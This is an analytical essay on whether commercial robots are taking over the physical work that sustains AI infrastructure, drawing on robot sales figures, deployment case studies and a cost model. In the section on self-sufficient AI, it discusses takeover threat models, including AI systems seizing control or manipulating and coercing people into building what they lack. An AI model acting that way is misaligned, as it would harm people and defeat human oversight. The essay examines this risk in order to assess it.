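# Whether commercial robotics targets the tasks that sustain AI infrastructure

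## The physical work that AI depends on

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on computer chips in data centers, which are large buildings full of servers, with cooling equipment and high-capacity connections to the electricity grid. People build, repair and replace this equipment, and others mine the ores and run the factories needed to make it. Commercial robotics companies sell machines that do physical work, mainly for use in warehouses, factories and homes. The question of whether they will also automate the work that keeps AI running has come up mostly in arguments about whether AI could do without humans.

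In a 2023 essay on why he does not worry about AI taking over the world, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, wrote that there are "few if any robots with the agility and manual dexterity" to repair overhead power lines or underground fiber-optic cables, drive delivery trucks, or replace failed servers. Replying to readers under the essay, he concluded that people should keep AI away from the control of weapons and other key infrastructure, and worry less about preventing hostile AI from existing at all. He kept to this general position in a later Understanding AI essay, *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, about a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. There he wrote that a rogue AI would start out at a massive material disadvantage to governments and large corporations.

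Lee's list describes robots in 2023, so we should test whether it is still accurate and whether ordinary commerce will make it wrong. One reader replied at the time that all of this was "due to change soon" and proposed a ban on dexterous robots, partly so that computers would still depend on people.

In 2026, Cotra and Lee returned to the subject in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate for the magazine *Asterisk*. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do.) Lee granted that Waymo, a driverless taxi company, now has working self-driving technology, though he expects it to take years to spread. That weakens one item on the list, but he also added mining, logging, climbing telephone poles to replace fiber, and moving through crawl spaces to connect it.

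### From ore to running server

The AI production stack is everything physical that AI systems need to run and multiply: mines, materials plants, chip factories, power supply, data centers and the transport between them.

The physical work that AI depends on begins with mining. Quartz supplies the silicon in chips, and copper goes into the wiring of nearly everything else. Miners drill, blast, load and haul, and mechanics keep the trucks and crushers running, often at remote sites. Lee points out that if a material comes from a particular mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do whatever the machines there cannot.

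Materials plants then turn quartz into silicon, purify it, grow it into large crystals and slice the crystals into wafers, the thin discs on which chips are made. Furnace operators and laboratory staff monitor purity, and maintenance crews reline furnaces and clear blocked pipes.

The wafers go to a fab, a factory that makes semiconductor chips. Lithography machines print circuit patterns onto the wafer with light, and other machines etch the patterns in and add new layers, repeating the process many times. Lee supposes that fabs have already automated most of their routine tasks and that people work the night shift because machines sometimes need fixing, though he admits he does not know the industry well. He worries more about tacit knowledge, the skill that workers have and pass on by practice but that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished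 but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because so much depends on individual engineers who know which settings keep a given machine working properly.

Factory workers mount the finished chips on circuit boards and build the boards into servers. Meanwhile, construction crews put up the data center, electricians wire it and pipefitters install its cooling. Once it is running, technicians replace failed drives, cables and whole servers. Plant operators run the power stations, and line crews maintain the power lines. Drivers, sailors and dockworkers move goods between all of these stages, and much of their work is loading and unloading, which a self-driving truck does not do.

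It is hard to draw a boundary around the stack. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, said she found it hard to separate the chips and energy that support AI from the rest of the economy. A fab needs pumps and gloves, the pump factory needs steel, and steel requires miners, who need food. The farm that feeds the miners is therefore part of the stack unless machines replace them. Cotra guessed that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agreed. She offered the guess while explaining that she would like someone to map the stack in detail, count the people in it and track the number over time.

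### Operation, maintenance, replacement and expansion

Every stage involves four kinds of work, and the effects of neglecting each would take a different amount of time to appear. Cotra makes a similar distinction between upkeep and growth but gives no timescales, and nobody can estimate them much more precisely than to an order of magnitude.

Operation means running a machine as its designers intended. An electric grid has to match supply to demand from second to second, and automatic controls do most of this. But without fuel deliveries and control-room staff to handle disturbances, blackouts would probably begin within hours or days in some places and within weeks in others. A data center's backup generators typically hold enough fuel for a day or two.

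Maintenance keeps a machine working or gets it working again. The effects of neglecting it would appear over days to months. A storm can bring down a power line at any time of year, and a large data center loses some components every day. Operators install spares for this reason, so the first unrepaired failures reduce computing capacity only slightly. The loss is greater when a cooling pump fails after its standby has already failed.

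Replacement means swapping a machine for a newly made one, and neglecting it would take years to have a serious effect. Companies commonly plan to use a server for about five or six years and a large transformer for several decades. Replacement is also the reason a data center depends on the rest of the stack. If every fab and quartz mine in the world stopped, the servers would keep running as long as stocks of spare parts lasted.

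Expansion adds machines to those already in service. Without it, nothing breaks, but the number of AI systems stops growing, though perhaps not immediately. Cotra points out that AI systems could for a while fit more copies of themselves onto the same hardware by making their code more efficient.

The jobs on Lee's original list are therefore among the most urgent. They maintain lines, cables and servers that are already running, and a gap in that work would cause harm long before a gap in mining did. Automating a machine's operation also doesn't remove the need for maintenance, and may add to it. A driverless truck still needs a mechanic, who must now look after sensors as well as brakes. Similarly, any robot that repairs AI infrastructure becomes part of it and will need repair itself. Lee saw a similar problem with Starship, whose small wheeled robots deliver lunch along sidewalks. The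 robots worked well when he visited them at George Mason University six years before the debate, but they are still not everywhere. He suspects that the effort of making them reliable and the labor of maintaining them are among the reasons.

### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026 Cotra proposed a milestone, self-sufficient AI, that makes the question of dependence precise. It is a set of AI systems, together with the physical infrastructure that enables them, such that if every human suddenly died, "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely." The infrastructure includes the chips, the industries that produce and power them, and the robots that can build and maintain those industries. A data center that ran unattended for five years on stored parts would not qualify, because its AI systems would have to keep multiplying, which eventually requires mining, making wafers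 and building power stations.

AI systems could be able to do every job in the stack and still not meet the definition, if people went on building and maintaining the power plants. If everyone then died, the AI systems might not build and deploy robots in time to save the grid they run on, although Cotra allows that they might find some creative solution. She considers it an advantage that the definition depends on deployment. She expects AI companies, fabs and the makers of fab equipment to race to automate themselves as soon as AI can do the work, and she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. This is a prediction about what businesses will pay for, so what they pay for now is directly relevant evidence. The prediction also partly explains why her forecast and Lee's are decades apart.

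Cotra calls self-sufficiency a late milestone. She suggests tracking less demanding milestones that would come earlier, such as how many people a given population of AI systems needs, and whether those people must be experts or could follow an AI's instructions.

The milestone matters to the question of AI takeover because AI systems that killed everyone before reaching it would destroy themselves too. But AI systems could be dangerous before then. Cotra thinks they could plausibly seize and keep control while still relying on people for key physical tasks, or could manipulate or coerce some people into building what the systems lacked.

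### What it means to target a task

Saying that robotics "targets" a task can mean that a firm sells a machine for it. Boston Dynamics, for instance, sells Stretch, a robot that unloads cardboard boxes from containers. *Where autonomy works*, a 2026 assessment by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates Stretch's price at $300,000 to $500,000. "Targets" can also mean that money and research are going into the task, whether or not anyone has a finished product. In cooking, for example, robots have grilled meat and made a sandwich but have not attempted a complete recipe. More loosely, it can mean that skills robots learn on other work would carry over to the task.

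Computer cabling shows how far these senses can diverge. Epoch AI found no robot that had attempted to connect all the cables inside a desktop computer's case, where space is tight and visibility is poor. But CATL, a battery maker, uses humanoid robots for a related task, pushing connectors on flexible cables into battery packs, and claims 99 percent reliability at human speed. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 has plugged in and removed power, USB and network cables on the front panel of a computer. If such skills carried over to the inside of a server, a battery factory would have helped pay for robots that do part of a data-center technician's job, even though no one had been aiming at data centers. However, Epoch AI cautions against assuming that a skill transfers unless someone has explicitly shown it, because most demonstrations feature robots that their makers have tuned to one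 task in one setting.

Much of the disagreement between Cotra and Lee is about this carry-over. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do the hard part of the stack. These robots are meant to learn many tasks with one body, which is often but not always humanoid. Her analogy is to language models, which picked up coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time from very broad training. Lee expects special-purpose robots, each built for one task or a narrow family of tasks, to remain cheaper, more durable and easier to repair for most jobs. A person would work alongside to carry parts to the robot or unload the truck. He expects firms to automate 95 to 99 percent of a job, hire someone for the rest, and have little reason to go further. A long catalog of products aimed at the AI stack could therefore coexist with continued dependence on people if Lee is right, and an empty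 one might mean very little if Cotra is right.

### Grades of deployment

There is a large gap between a robot doing a task in a video and doing it at work. Epoch AI sorts tasks into five categories, three for stages of laboratory work and two for deployment. To judge how much AI depends on people, it helps to merge some of the laboratory stages and to divide routine use by whether a person has to be nearby.

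| Deployment grade | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| No robot | No machine does the whole job, even in a laboratory | Assembling flat-pack furniture. A robot at Berkeley positions planks for a simple shelf, and a person drives the screws |
| Demonstration | A robot has done the job under conditions its makers chose | Sorting parcels on a conveyor belt. A humanoid from the firm Figure did so for an hour, at about a quarter of a worker's speed |
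| Pilot | Robots do the job for real users, in a few places or within narrow limits | Delivering lunch by sidewalk robot on a single university campus |
| Routine use with people on hand | Robots do the job as a matter of business, and staff nearby help when needed | Unloading boxes from a container. Stretch works by itself once an employee has brought it to the right spot |
| Routine use without people on site | Robots do the job while nobody is there | Vacuuming the floor of an empty apartment |

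The examples from Berkeley, Figure and Boston Dynamics follow Epoch AI's findings. Each grade applies to a task, and it can make the robot look more capable than it is. The robot vacuum gets the top grade for cleaning the floor, but its owner still has to empty the bin and pull hair out of the brushes. This work is the remaining human share, the part of a job that people still do after robots have taken over what they can. For Stretch, that share is mostly moving the robot around.

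Epoch AI's grades are also limited to autonomous robots. This excludes the large majority of industrial robots now in use, which follow fixed scripts or rely on teleoperation (control of a robot from a distance, movement by movement). A robot that needs a full-time operator may be a poor purchase for a factory owner who wants to save on wages, but it matters more to the question of whether AI needs people, because the operator can be a program. For example, a power-line robot that a lineworker steers from the ground has almost no autonomy, but it already has the reach and grip for the work, so a good enough AI system could take over the controls without better hardware.

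## What commercial robots are bought to do

Most professional robots work in factories. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), which summarizes the trade body's yearly World Robotics survey, factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11 percent more than in 2024, bringing the number in service to about 5 million. *Dünyada fabrikalarda çalışan robot sayısı rekor kırdı* (2026), a report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, gives the more exact figures of 603,000 and 5.08 million. China installed 59 percent of the new robots and the United States, in second place, about 6 percent. The federation expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

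An industrial robot is typically a programmable arm that repeats a set of movements at a fixed station. Even in manufacturing, people far outnumber robots. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) puts the world average at 152 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, or about one for every 66. South Korea has the highest ratio, with roughly one robot for every nine employees.

### Industrial robots by industry and task

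The electronics industry is one of the largest buyers of robots. It installed 128,899 in 2024, according to AgriTechTomorrow's *Industrial robotics in 2025* (2025), a trade article that also promotes the robot maker Robotnik. That is nearly a quarter of that year's total, which we estimated from the International Federation of Robotics' growth rate. In the United States, the car industry is the largest buyer, with 13,500 of the 38,000 robots installed in 2025, according to preliminary figures in the federation's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026).

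The electronics industry includes companies that make chips, circuit boards and servers, so some of the robots in the electronics figure already help produce AI hardware. But the industry also makes phones and household appliances, and the figure doesn't show how many robots make equipment that ends up in a data center.

The most common task for industrial robots is handling, which means moving things between machines or packing and stacking them. It accounted for about half of new industrial robots in the International Federation of Robotics' surveys from the early 2020s, well ahead of welding and assembly. The federation's press photographs illustrate the variety of tasks. In one, a robot stacks 11-kilogram boxes of liquor on pallets. Others show robots welding car bodies, assembling and testing smartphones, or placing eyeshadow palettes in their packaging. At a semiconductor plant that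 the engineering company ABB runs in Lenzburg, Switzerland, small mobile robots carry materials.

Nearly all of this work is operation rather than maintenance. The parts are mostly identical, and they arrive at a known place in a known position. A robot can weld thousands of car bodies without having to find out why a weld failed, and a technician repairs the robot when it breaks down.

### Service robots

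The International Federation of Robotics uses the term "service robots" for robots that work outside production lines. Suppliers sold almost 250,000 of them for professional use in 2025, according to its *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Transport and logistics accounted for 117,500, or 47 percent. Hospitality came second, mostly with robots that guide visitors, display information or let someone attend remotely by video. Cleaning robots came third, and most of those clean floors.

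That announcement gives no number for inspection and maintenance, the category closest to the upkeep of AI infrastructure, but the previous year's edition does. The table combines figures from the International Federation of Robotics' *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025) with the transport figure from the federation's *Service Robots See Global Growth Boom* (2025), which draws on the same survey.

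| Use | Professional service robots sold in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Transport and logistics | 102,900 |
| Hospitality | More than 42,000 |
| Cleaning | More than 25,000 |
| Agriculture | Close to 19,500 |
| Search and rescue, security | 3,128 |
| Inspection and maintenance | Close to 2,800 |

Suppliers sold about 37 transport robots for every robot meant for inspection or maintenance. Robots that do maintenance are probably an even smaller share than this ratio suggests, because the category combines robots that only inspect equipment with robots that repair it, and inspection is much easier. The International Federation of Robotics' *Foreword WR 2025 Service Robots* (2025) lists inspection robots among interesting markets, but adds that some of the listed systems have yet to reach scale.

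The count of 2,800 is nevertheless shaky. The federation reports it as an increase of 2,476 percent, which implies sales of about 110 robots the year before. The jump could reflect real growth from a small base, or a large supplier answering the survey for the first time. The 2026 edition draws on a sample of 238 suppliers, while the federation knew of 944 producers of service robots in 2025. The federation does not scale the results up to the whole industry, and it strongly discourages comparing editions, which can disagree about the same year. Growth of 21 percent in transport robots, to 117,500, implies sales of about 97,000 in 2024, but the previous edition reported 102,900 for that year.

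The true number of inspection and maintenance robots could therefore be several times higher, but it would have to be dozens of times higher to match the number of transport robots. Unit counts are also a poor measure of value, since one robot that crawls through a pipe at a power station might save more money than a fleet of carts.

### Two counts of humanoids

Humanoids are the best-known general-purpose robots but are still a small part of the market. The International Federation of Robotics reports sales of about 7,000 full-size humanoids in 2025, roughly one for every 86 industrial robots installed that year. This figure includes only humanoids taller than 140 centimeters and intended for commercial or professional use beyond research and entertainment.

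Market research firms count more broadly and get larger numbers. Counterpoint Research (2026) found that makers shipped over 22,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, and it expects more than 50,000 for the whole year. More than 60 percent of the robots shipped in the first half went to either entertainment and performance or data production and research. Service and guidance, such as work in shops, accounted for about 19 percent, manufacturing for 13 percent, and warehousing for 5 percent.

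"Data production" means making recordings that robots learn from. Typically, an operator guides a robot through a task many times while the robot records camera images and its joint movements. A robot bought for this purpose may spend its day sorting parcels that don't need sorting. Its owner is paying for future skills, so these purchases may matter more in the long run than the robots' current work suggests.

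Smart Analytics Global, another research firm, counts about 19,100 humanoids in the same market, reasonably close to Counterpoint's total. It assigns over 70 percent of them, or more than 13,000 robots, to industrial and commercial use. That is hard to reconcile with Counterpoint's figures for service, manufacturing and warehousing, which add up to about 8,000.

Counterpoint does not define "humanoid" in its announcement or say exactly where one use ends and another begins, so we cannot settle the disagreement from the definitions. The disagreement may come from different uses of the word "commercial", though this is a guess. Counterpoint notes that Chinese companies rent out many of AGIBOT's X2 robots for performances. Those companies are commercial customers, so a different analyst could reasonably put the robots under commercial use. Moving around 5,000 robots from one heading to the other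 would remove most of the conflict.

Counterpoint's forecast implies that makers shipped about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, more than twice the federation's figure. The federation's minimum height explains part of the gap. The G1, from the Chinese company Unitree, is one of the best-selling models, but it is about 130 centimeters tall, too short for the federation to count. Counterpoint also seems to include two-armed robots on wheels, since it discusses one from the Chinese maker Galbot alongside the rest.

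The shares for manufacturing and warehousing are the most informative about AI's dependence on people. Together they come to about 4,000 robots in six months, while factories probably installed around 300,000 ordinary industrial robots over the same period.

### In the warehouse

One of the longest-running paid jobs for a humanoid is at a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, which the logistics company GXO runs for the clothing brand Spanx. The robot is Digit, a two-legged machine from the American firm Agility Robotics. Workers pick clothes from the shelves into open plastic bins, and wheeled robots carry the bins across the building. Digit lifts bins off the wheeled robots one at a time, carries each a few steps and sets it down on a conveyor belt.

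In June 2024, GXO signed a multi-year agreement to pay for Digit as a service, much as it might hire temporary staff. The International Federation of Robotics reports that this is already the dominant business model for service robots in the United States.

In November 2025 Agility announced that Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes at the site. This is an achievement for a walking robot but a modest amount of work. Averaged over the 17 months since the agreement, it comes to fewer than 300 totes per weekday, which a person taking 15 seconds per tote could move in a little over an hour. Digit presumably moved more on good days, as deployments usually start slowly.

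Digit also needs its own work area. A robot that balances on two legs can fall over if someone cuts its power, so the usual emergency stop does not make it safe to stand beside. Its job counts as routine use with people on hand on the scale of deployment grades, at least at this one site. People still pick and pack the clothes and look after Digit, among other tasks.

### In the car plant

Carmakers have led the way in trying humanoid robots, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026*. One of the more detailed records comes from BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where the Californian company Figure deployed its Figure 02 robots for about eleven months. Figure published its results in November 2025.

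The robot loaded a welding station. It took sheet-metal parts from a rack and placed them in a fixture (a frame that holds parts in position) to within about 5 millimeters. Conventional robot arms then welded them together. Each round of three parts had to finish within 84 seconds, with at most 37 seconds for loading. Figure aimed for the robot to place more than 99 percent of parts correctly in each shift, without human intervention.

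According to Figure, the robots worked ten-hour shifts on weekdays, ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts, which went into over 30,000 cars. The hours amount to about 125 full shifts, or roughly half the weekdays in the eleven months. Figure said the forearm failed most often because it packs motors, wiring and joints into a small space. The company later retired the robots. Figure sells the robots and supplied all these numbers, but the task is simple enough that it would be hard to miscount the finished parts badly.

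The humanoid fed parts to other robots. The plant had left this part of the job to people because racks vary slightly and conventional arms cope poorly with variation. The work was useful, but the humanoid did not weld, diagnose faults at the station or repair the arms.

Other manufacturers are adopting robots for similar work. Counterpoint Research reports that AGIBOT has placed groups of its G2 robots on production lines at Joyson Electronics, which makes car components, and Longcheer Technology, which makes consumer electronics. Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics, announced in January 2026 that the Atlas humanoid would start work at its car plant in Georgia in 2028. Atlas will first arrange parts in the order they are used on the assembly line, and Hyundai hopes to have it assembling components by 2030.

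### In the home

Households buy far more robots than businesses do. The International Federation of Robotics reports that suppliers sold almost 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025. Its summary shows that 97 percent of consumer robots were for domestic tasks in 2024. Most of these are robot vacuums and lawn mowers, which each do one chore. Suppliers sold 536 robots that care for people at home.

General-purpose household robots are much newer. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for NEO, a soft-bodied humanoid for the home, at $20,000 or $499 a month. If NEO cannot do a chore on its own, its owner can schedule a 1X employee to steer it remotely, using its cameras. When the technology columnist Joanna Stern tried NEO for the *Wall Street Journal* that month, an operator controlled it throughout. It took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the refrigerator and about five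 minutes to put three items in the dishwasher.

Autonomous robots have since done better on the same chore, though in demonstrations. In January 2026 Figure released a video of its robot emptying a dishwasher, putting the dishes away and loading it again in about four minutes. Figure said no operator was involved. The robot had to walk while carrying dishes, open and close cupboards, and handle breakable objects. These tasks are considerably more varied than loading a welding fixture, but the robot did them in one kitchen that Figure had chosen, and the video does not show how many attempts failed.

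Consistent with these cases, the federation finds that most applications of humanoids in 2026 are still specialized and often require teleoperation. It also finds that the lack of a strong business case, especially in industry, is holding back wider use.

### Which customers the makers have in mind

Few, if any, power companies, chip factories, mines or data-center operators appear as customers in Counterpoint Research's account of the five largest humanoid makers, which together shipped 86 percent of the robots it counted. We would expect to see such customers if the makers of general-purpose robots were targeting AI infrastructure.

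| Maker | Humanoids shipped, first half of 2026 | Uses and customers that Counterpoint describes |
|---|---|---|
| AGIBOT | About 9,700 | Performance, guidance, research, data production, electronics and car-parts lines |
| Unitree | More than 7,000 | Research and education |
| Galbot | More than 1,100 | Pharmacies, heavy-load industry and logistics, tests on battery lines |
| UBTECH | About 1,000 | Car and electronics manufacturing, with a new brand for the home |
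| Leju Robotics | 650 | Data-production and training centers, industrial partners |

The customers closest to AI infrastructure are the electronics companies that buy from AGIBOT and UBTECH, and the battery maker CATL, where Galbot tested its robots in March. The market summary is not a full customer list and probably leaves out small trials, but it suggests that AI infrastructure is at most a minor market for these firms. The American makers' best-known deployments support the same conclusion. Agility has concentrated on warehouses and factories, 1X on homes, and Figure on both.

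One plan would use humanoid robots directly in making AI hardware. Foxconn, the Taiwanese manufacturer that assembles servers for Nvidia, announced in 2025 that it would use humanoids at its new AI server plant in Houston. The robots would help make new servers, which is a different job from repairing a server in a crowded rack, although both involve handling cables and small components.

Boston Dynamics does sell a robot, the four-legged Spot, to several of the industries missing from the table. Spot patrols power facilities, chip factories and mines, where it reads gauges, listens for leaks and takes thermal images of equipment that may be overheating. If it finds a hot bearing, a mechanic has to replace the part. Specialized suppliers make most of the robots that do heavier or more delicate work in these industries, such as driverless mine trucks and machines that handle data-center hardware.

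## Why robotics firms choose the tasks they do

A robotics firm pays for most of a robot's development before it sells the first one, so it looks for work that many customers need done in nearly the same way. Warehouse work fits this description much better than most repair work in the AI production stack. However, a data-center operator or chip maker may be willing to pay far more for a quick repair than a retailer would to move a box, which could offset this disadvantage.

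### What makes a task attractive

The number of similar jobs limits how many robots a firm can sell. A robot that unloads containers for one retailer needs few changes to do the same for another. Power-line repair employs fewer people. Utilities also use different poles, voltages and fittings, so the maker may have to adapt its machine for each customer.

A robot has fewer movements to master when the work is repetitive. Hand laborers usually do repetitive work that they learn in a month or less, according to *Hand Laborers and Material Movers*, an entry in the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' guide to occupations. Apprenticeships for lineworkers can last up to three years, according to the bureau's *Electrical Power-Line Installers and Repairers*, and lineworkers have to find the cause of a fault before they can fix it.

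But repetition also wears robots out. According to an article in the Hindustan Times, making a robot do a task once is much easier than making one that does it hundreds of times a day for years. Reflex, a Brooklyn company that makes a humanoid on wheels, wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends. A wire that bends every five seconds for 4,000 hours a year would reach that number in about seven years.

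Work is more predictable in controlled surroundings. A warehouse owner can provide level floors, good lighting and bins of one size. Lineworkers, by contrast, climb poles and towers outdoors in all weather, and they are busiest after storms.

A robot that stands idle still costs its owner money, so makers prefer jobs that fill many hours. A warehouse robot can work two shifts in the same spot, while a line-repair robot would spend much of its time on a truck or waiting for something to break. Homes are an exception. According to the Hindustan Times article, robots will probably start mainly with low-value, low-intensity work, perhaps around the home. A household robot may be busy for only an hour or two a day, but it doesn't need to be as durable, and there are many millions of homes.

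Mistakes also do less harm in some jobs than in others. Dropping a box might cost a few dollars, whereas a mistake on a live power line can kill someone or black out a neighborhood.

Finally, some work is easier to record for training. Robots can learn movements quickly in simulation, but they perform well only until an unexpected curb or wall interrupts them, which Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, calls the "blind gymnast" problem. According to the Hindustan Times, the San Francisco startup Asimov therefore pays people to wear sensors while they work. It also runs a cleaning company whose cleaners wear sensors during a free three-hour visit for new customers. Later visits start at $10 an hour, since repeat recordings seem to be less valuable. AGIBOT records in a 3,000-square-meter "data factory" that includes a mock convenience store. Repairs to storm-damaged power lines would be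 much harder to record in bulk, because the faults are scattered and varied and few utilities would let a robot practice on a live line.

### The break-even cost of an hour of robot work

An owner saves money on a robot if an hour of its work costs less than the same amount of work by a person. The break-even cost, w, is the hourly labor cost at which the two are equally expensive:

w = [(R/N + P)/L + M]/H + e·c

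R is the cost of developing the robot and N is the number sold, so R/N is each robot's share of the development cost. P is the price of the machine without that share. Dividing the sum of R/N and P by L, the robot's life in years, gives the yearly cost of owning it. M is the yearly cost of upkeep and supervision, and H is the useful hours the robot works in a year. The last term covers mistakes, where e is the number of errors per hour and c is the cost of each. The formula leaves out interest and the maker's profit, which would make any robot more expensive.

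The two cases in this table are invented, and their results do not yet include the cost of errors.

| | Box moving (invented) | Line repair (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| R, development cost | $100 million | $100 million |
| N, robots sold | 10,000 | 200 |
| P, price per robot | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| L, years of life | 5 | 5 |
| M, yearly upkeep and supervision | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| H, useful hours a year | 4,000 | 1,000 |
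| w, before errors | $8 | $250 |

Each box-moving robot's share of the development cost is $10,000, which brings its total cost to $60,000, or $12,000 a year. Upkeep and supervision raise this to $32,000 a year, or $8 for each of its 4,000 hours of work. Each line-repair robot's share of the same development budget is $500,000, which brings its total cost to $1 million, or $200,000 a year. Upkeep and supervision raise this to $250,000 a year, or $250 an hour, because the robot does only 1,000 hours of useful work a year.

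Using the line robot more would lower its hourly cost far more than cutting its price. If its price fell to $50,000 and nothing else changed, an hour of its work would still cost $160. If someone else paid for all of its development, an hour would cost $150. Working 4,000 hours a year would cut that to $62.50, but the owner can't control how often lines break. Sharing the robot among utilities might add some hours.

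Mistakes would widen the gap. Suppose the box-moving robot makes a $4 mistake every two hours, while the line robot makes a $50,000 mistake every 1,000 hours. The box mover makes mistakes 500 times as often, but they cost only $2 an hour, compared with $50 for the line robot. People make mistakes too, so a buyer should count only those a robot makes beyond what a person would.

Success at a task also makes it easier to improve the robots that do it, because robots in use record training data. In a year, the 10,000 box movers could record 40 million hours of work, while the 200 line robots could record only 200,000. One Californian robotics executive estimates that a fleet of 10,000 robots could gather training data much faster than YouTube adds content, according to the Hindustan Times.

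General-purpose robots could change these results, which is one reason the disagreement between Cotra and Lee over robot design matters. If line crews could use a mass-market robot with a $50,000 price and a $10,000 share of development costs, an hour of use would cost $62, even at 1,000 hours a year. Spending another $20 million to train 200 of these robots for line repair would add only $20 an hour. Prices are already falling quickly, with the average for Unitree's humanoids dropping 72 percent, from 593,400 yuan in 2023 to 166,400 yuan in 2025, according to the Hindustan Times. But a robot for line repair would also need insulation, weatherproofing and a way to reach the line, which might make it expensive again.

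### How many people do each kind of work

The table gives US employment and wages for May 2025 from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). The last column is employment multiplied by the average yearly wage, an estimate of the most employers could save on wages if robots took over the entire occupation.

| Occupation | Employees | Median hourly wage | Total yearly wages |
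|---|---|---|---|
| Hand laborers and freight, stock and material movers | 2,950,280 | $19.35 | $125 billion |
| Stockers and order fillers | 2,833,810 | $17.95 | $112 billion |
| Electricians | 757,220 | $30.38 | $54 billion |
| Industrial machinery mechanics | 439,640 | $31.02 | $30 billion |
| Power-line installers and repairers | 131,070 | $45.83 | $12 billion |
| Semiconductor processing technicians | 31,460 | $24.73 | $1.9 billion |

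The first two occupations, which do much of the work in warehouses and stockrooms, employ 44 times as many people as power-line work. Lineworkers earn more than twice as much per hour, but their total wages are only about a twentieth as large. Semiconductor technicians, who run and adjust the machines that make chips, have total wages of less than 1 percent of the warehouse and stockroom total. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Semiconductor Processing Technicians* projects that their number will grow 11 percent from 2024 to 2034, which is fast but adds only 3,500 jobs.

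Industrial machinery mechanics are the largest group of repair workers in the table, and $30 billion would be an attractive market. But one mechanic might look after bottling lines and another paper mills, so the number of similar jobs is far smaller than the total. The figures also cover only the United States. Most advanced chips come from East Asia, so a maker of fab robots would have more potential customers than the American figures include. The survey has no separate category for data-center technicians.

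The hypothetical box-moving robot costs $8 an hour, compared with $19.35 for a laborer, but the $8 figure is optimistic. If the robot's price were $400,000, the middle of Epoch AI's estimate for Stretch, it would cost $25.50 an hour. American employers also pay for benefits and payroll taxes, which typically add around 40 percent to wages, so the laborer costs about $27 an hour. Stretch would then barely pay for itself unless it worked faster than a person. With benefits and payroll taxes included, a lineworker costs about $64 an hour, far less than $250 an hour but close to the $62 for the hypothetical mass-market robot.

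The Bureau of Labor Statistics does not expect robots to shrink warehouse work soon. It projects that employment of hand laborers and material movers as a whole will grow 4 percent from 2025 to 2035, but that employment of machine feeders, who load and unload machines much as Figure's robots did at BMW, will fall 13 percent. These projections suggest that robots will not soon take over every market that attracts robotics firms.

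### When speed is worth more than wages

A buyer who loses money whenever a machine is down may care more about how soon it works again than about saving wages. If a data center rents out 100,000 AI chips at $2 an hour each, a broken power line that stops them all costs it $200,000 an hour. The hypothetical line robot costs about $186,000 a year more than a lineworker for the same 1,000 hours, so it would recover that extra cost if it shortened such outages by one hour a year.

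This example assumes that the data center has no backup power, which is unusual. High stakes also make errors more expensive, and a botched repair that lengthened an outage by an hour would cancel the gain. But the example shows that an expensive robot can be worth buying even where few people do the work. Similarly, a fab with $10 billion in yearly sales makes over $1 million worth of chips an hour, far more than a technician's hourly pay.

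In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Collier argued that the financial case for automating a fab owned by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, is much clearer than the case for sidewalk delivery robots. Lee replied, "Are the people the bottleneck?" He said that replacing thousands of workers would save their salaries, but he doubted that it would be hugely profitable unless the fabs then ran dramatically faster.

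Collier answered that demand for chips could increase enormously, and that a shortage of people with the right training keeps coming up in discussions of bringing chip production back to the United States. Cotra agreed, though she focused mainly on building more fabs rather than speeding up existing ones. She said that AI companies already strain TSMC's capacity, and that TSMC isn't expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects within a year or two.

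Lee accepted that more fabs would be profitable, but was still unsure whether the obstacle is physical labor or the tacit knowledge of Taiwanese engineers. The distinction matters because a robot can supply the labor but not necessarily the knowledge.

Cotra's essay gives further reasons for expecting little resistance to automation. The AI industry isn't a highly regulated consumer business, its culture favors new technology, and AI companies already automate as much of their own research as they can. AI companies can also take over parts of the supply chain if their suppliers move too slowly. Their automation of research is good evidence that they are willing to automate, but most of that research happens on computers and requires no robots.

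Collier conceded that many industries further up the supply chain may have less incentive to automate than chip makers do. A company that makes pumps for fabs earns only the price of a pump, even if the lack of one would stop millions of dollars' worth of production. Its customers can also keep spare pumps, which is usually cheaper than paying the supplier to automate. An AI company could buy a few critical suppliers but would struggle to buy thousands.

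### Where skilled workers are scarce

The evidence of a shortage is strongest in construction. In a 2026 survey by two construction organizations, 58 percent of firms said data-center projects were increasing competition for workers, and 36 percent said the projects made openings harder to fill (Scripps News, *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch*). Skillit, a hiring platform, finds that data-center jobs pay about 32 percent more than other construction work. Google's data-center lead says the United States has hundreds of thousands of open skilled-trade jobs (Fore, 2026, *Google data center lead says ‘hundreds of thousands’ of skilled trade jobs*).

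This supports Collier and Cotra's claim that a shortage of workers can slow the expansion of AI infrastructure. But companies have so far responded largely by paying and training more people. Google, Meta and the investment firm BlackRock are putting hundreds of millions of dollars into apprenticeships, community colleges and other training, according to Business Report's *The AI data center boom is sparking fierce competition for skilled labor*, which summarizes a *New York Times* article. Meta, which has also tried robots in its data centers, offers a four-week course, while unions defend the traditional four-year apprenticeship. A month of training costs far less than developing a robot, so training is a sensible choice for any company that needs workers quickly.

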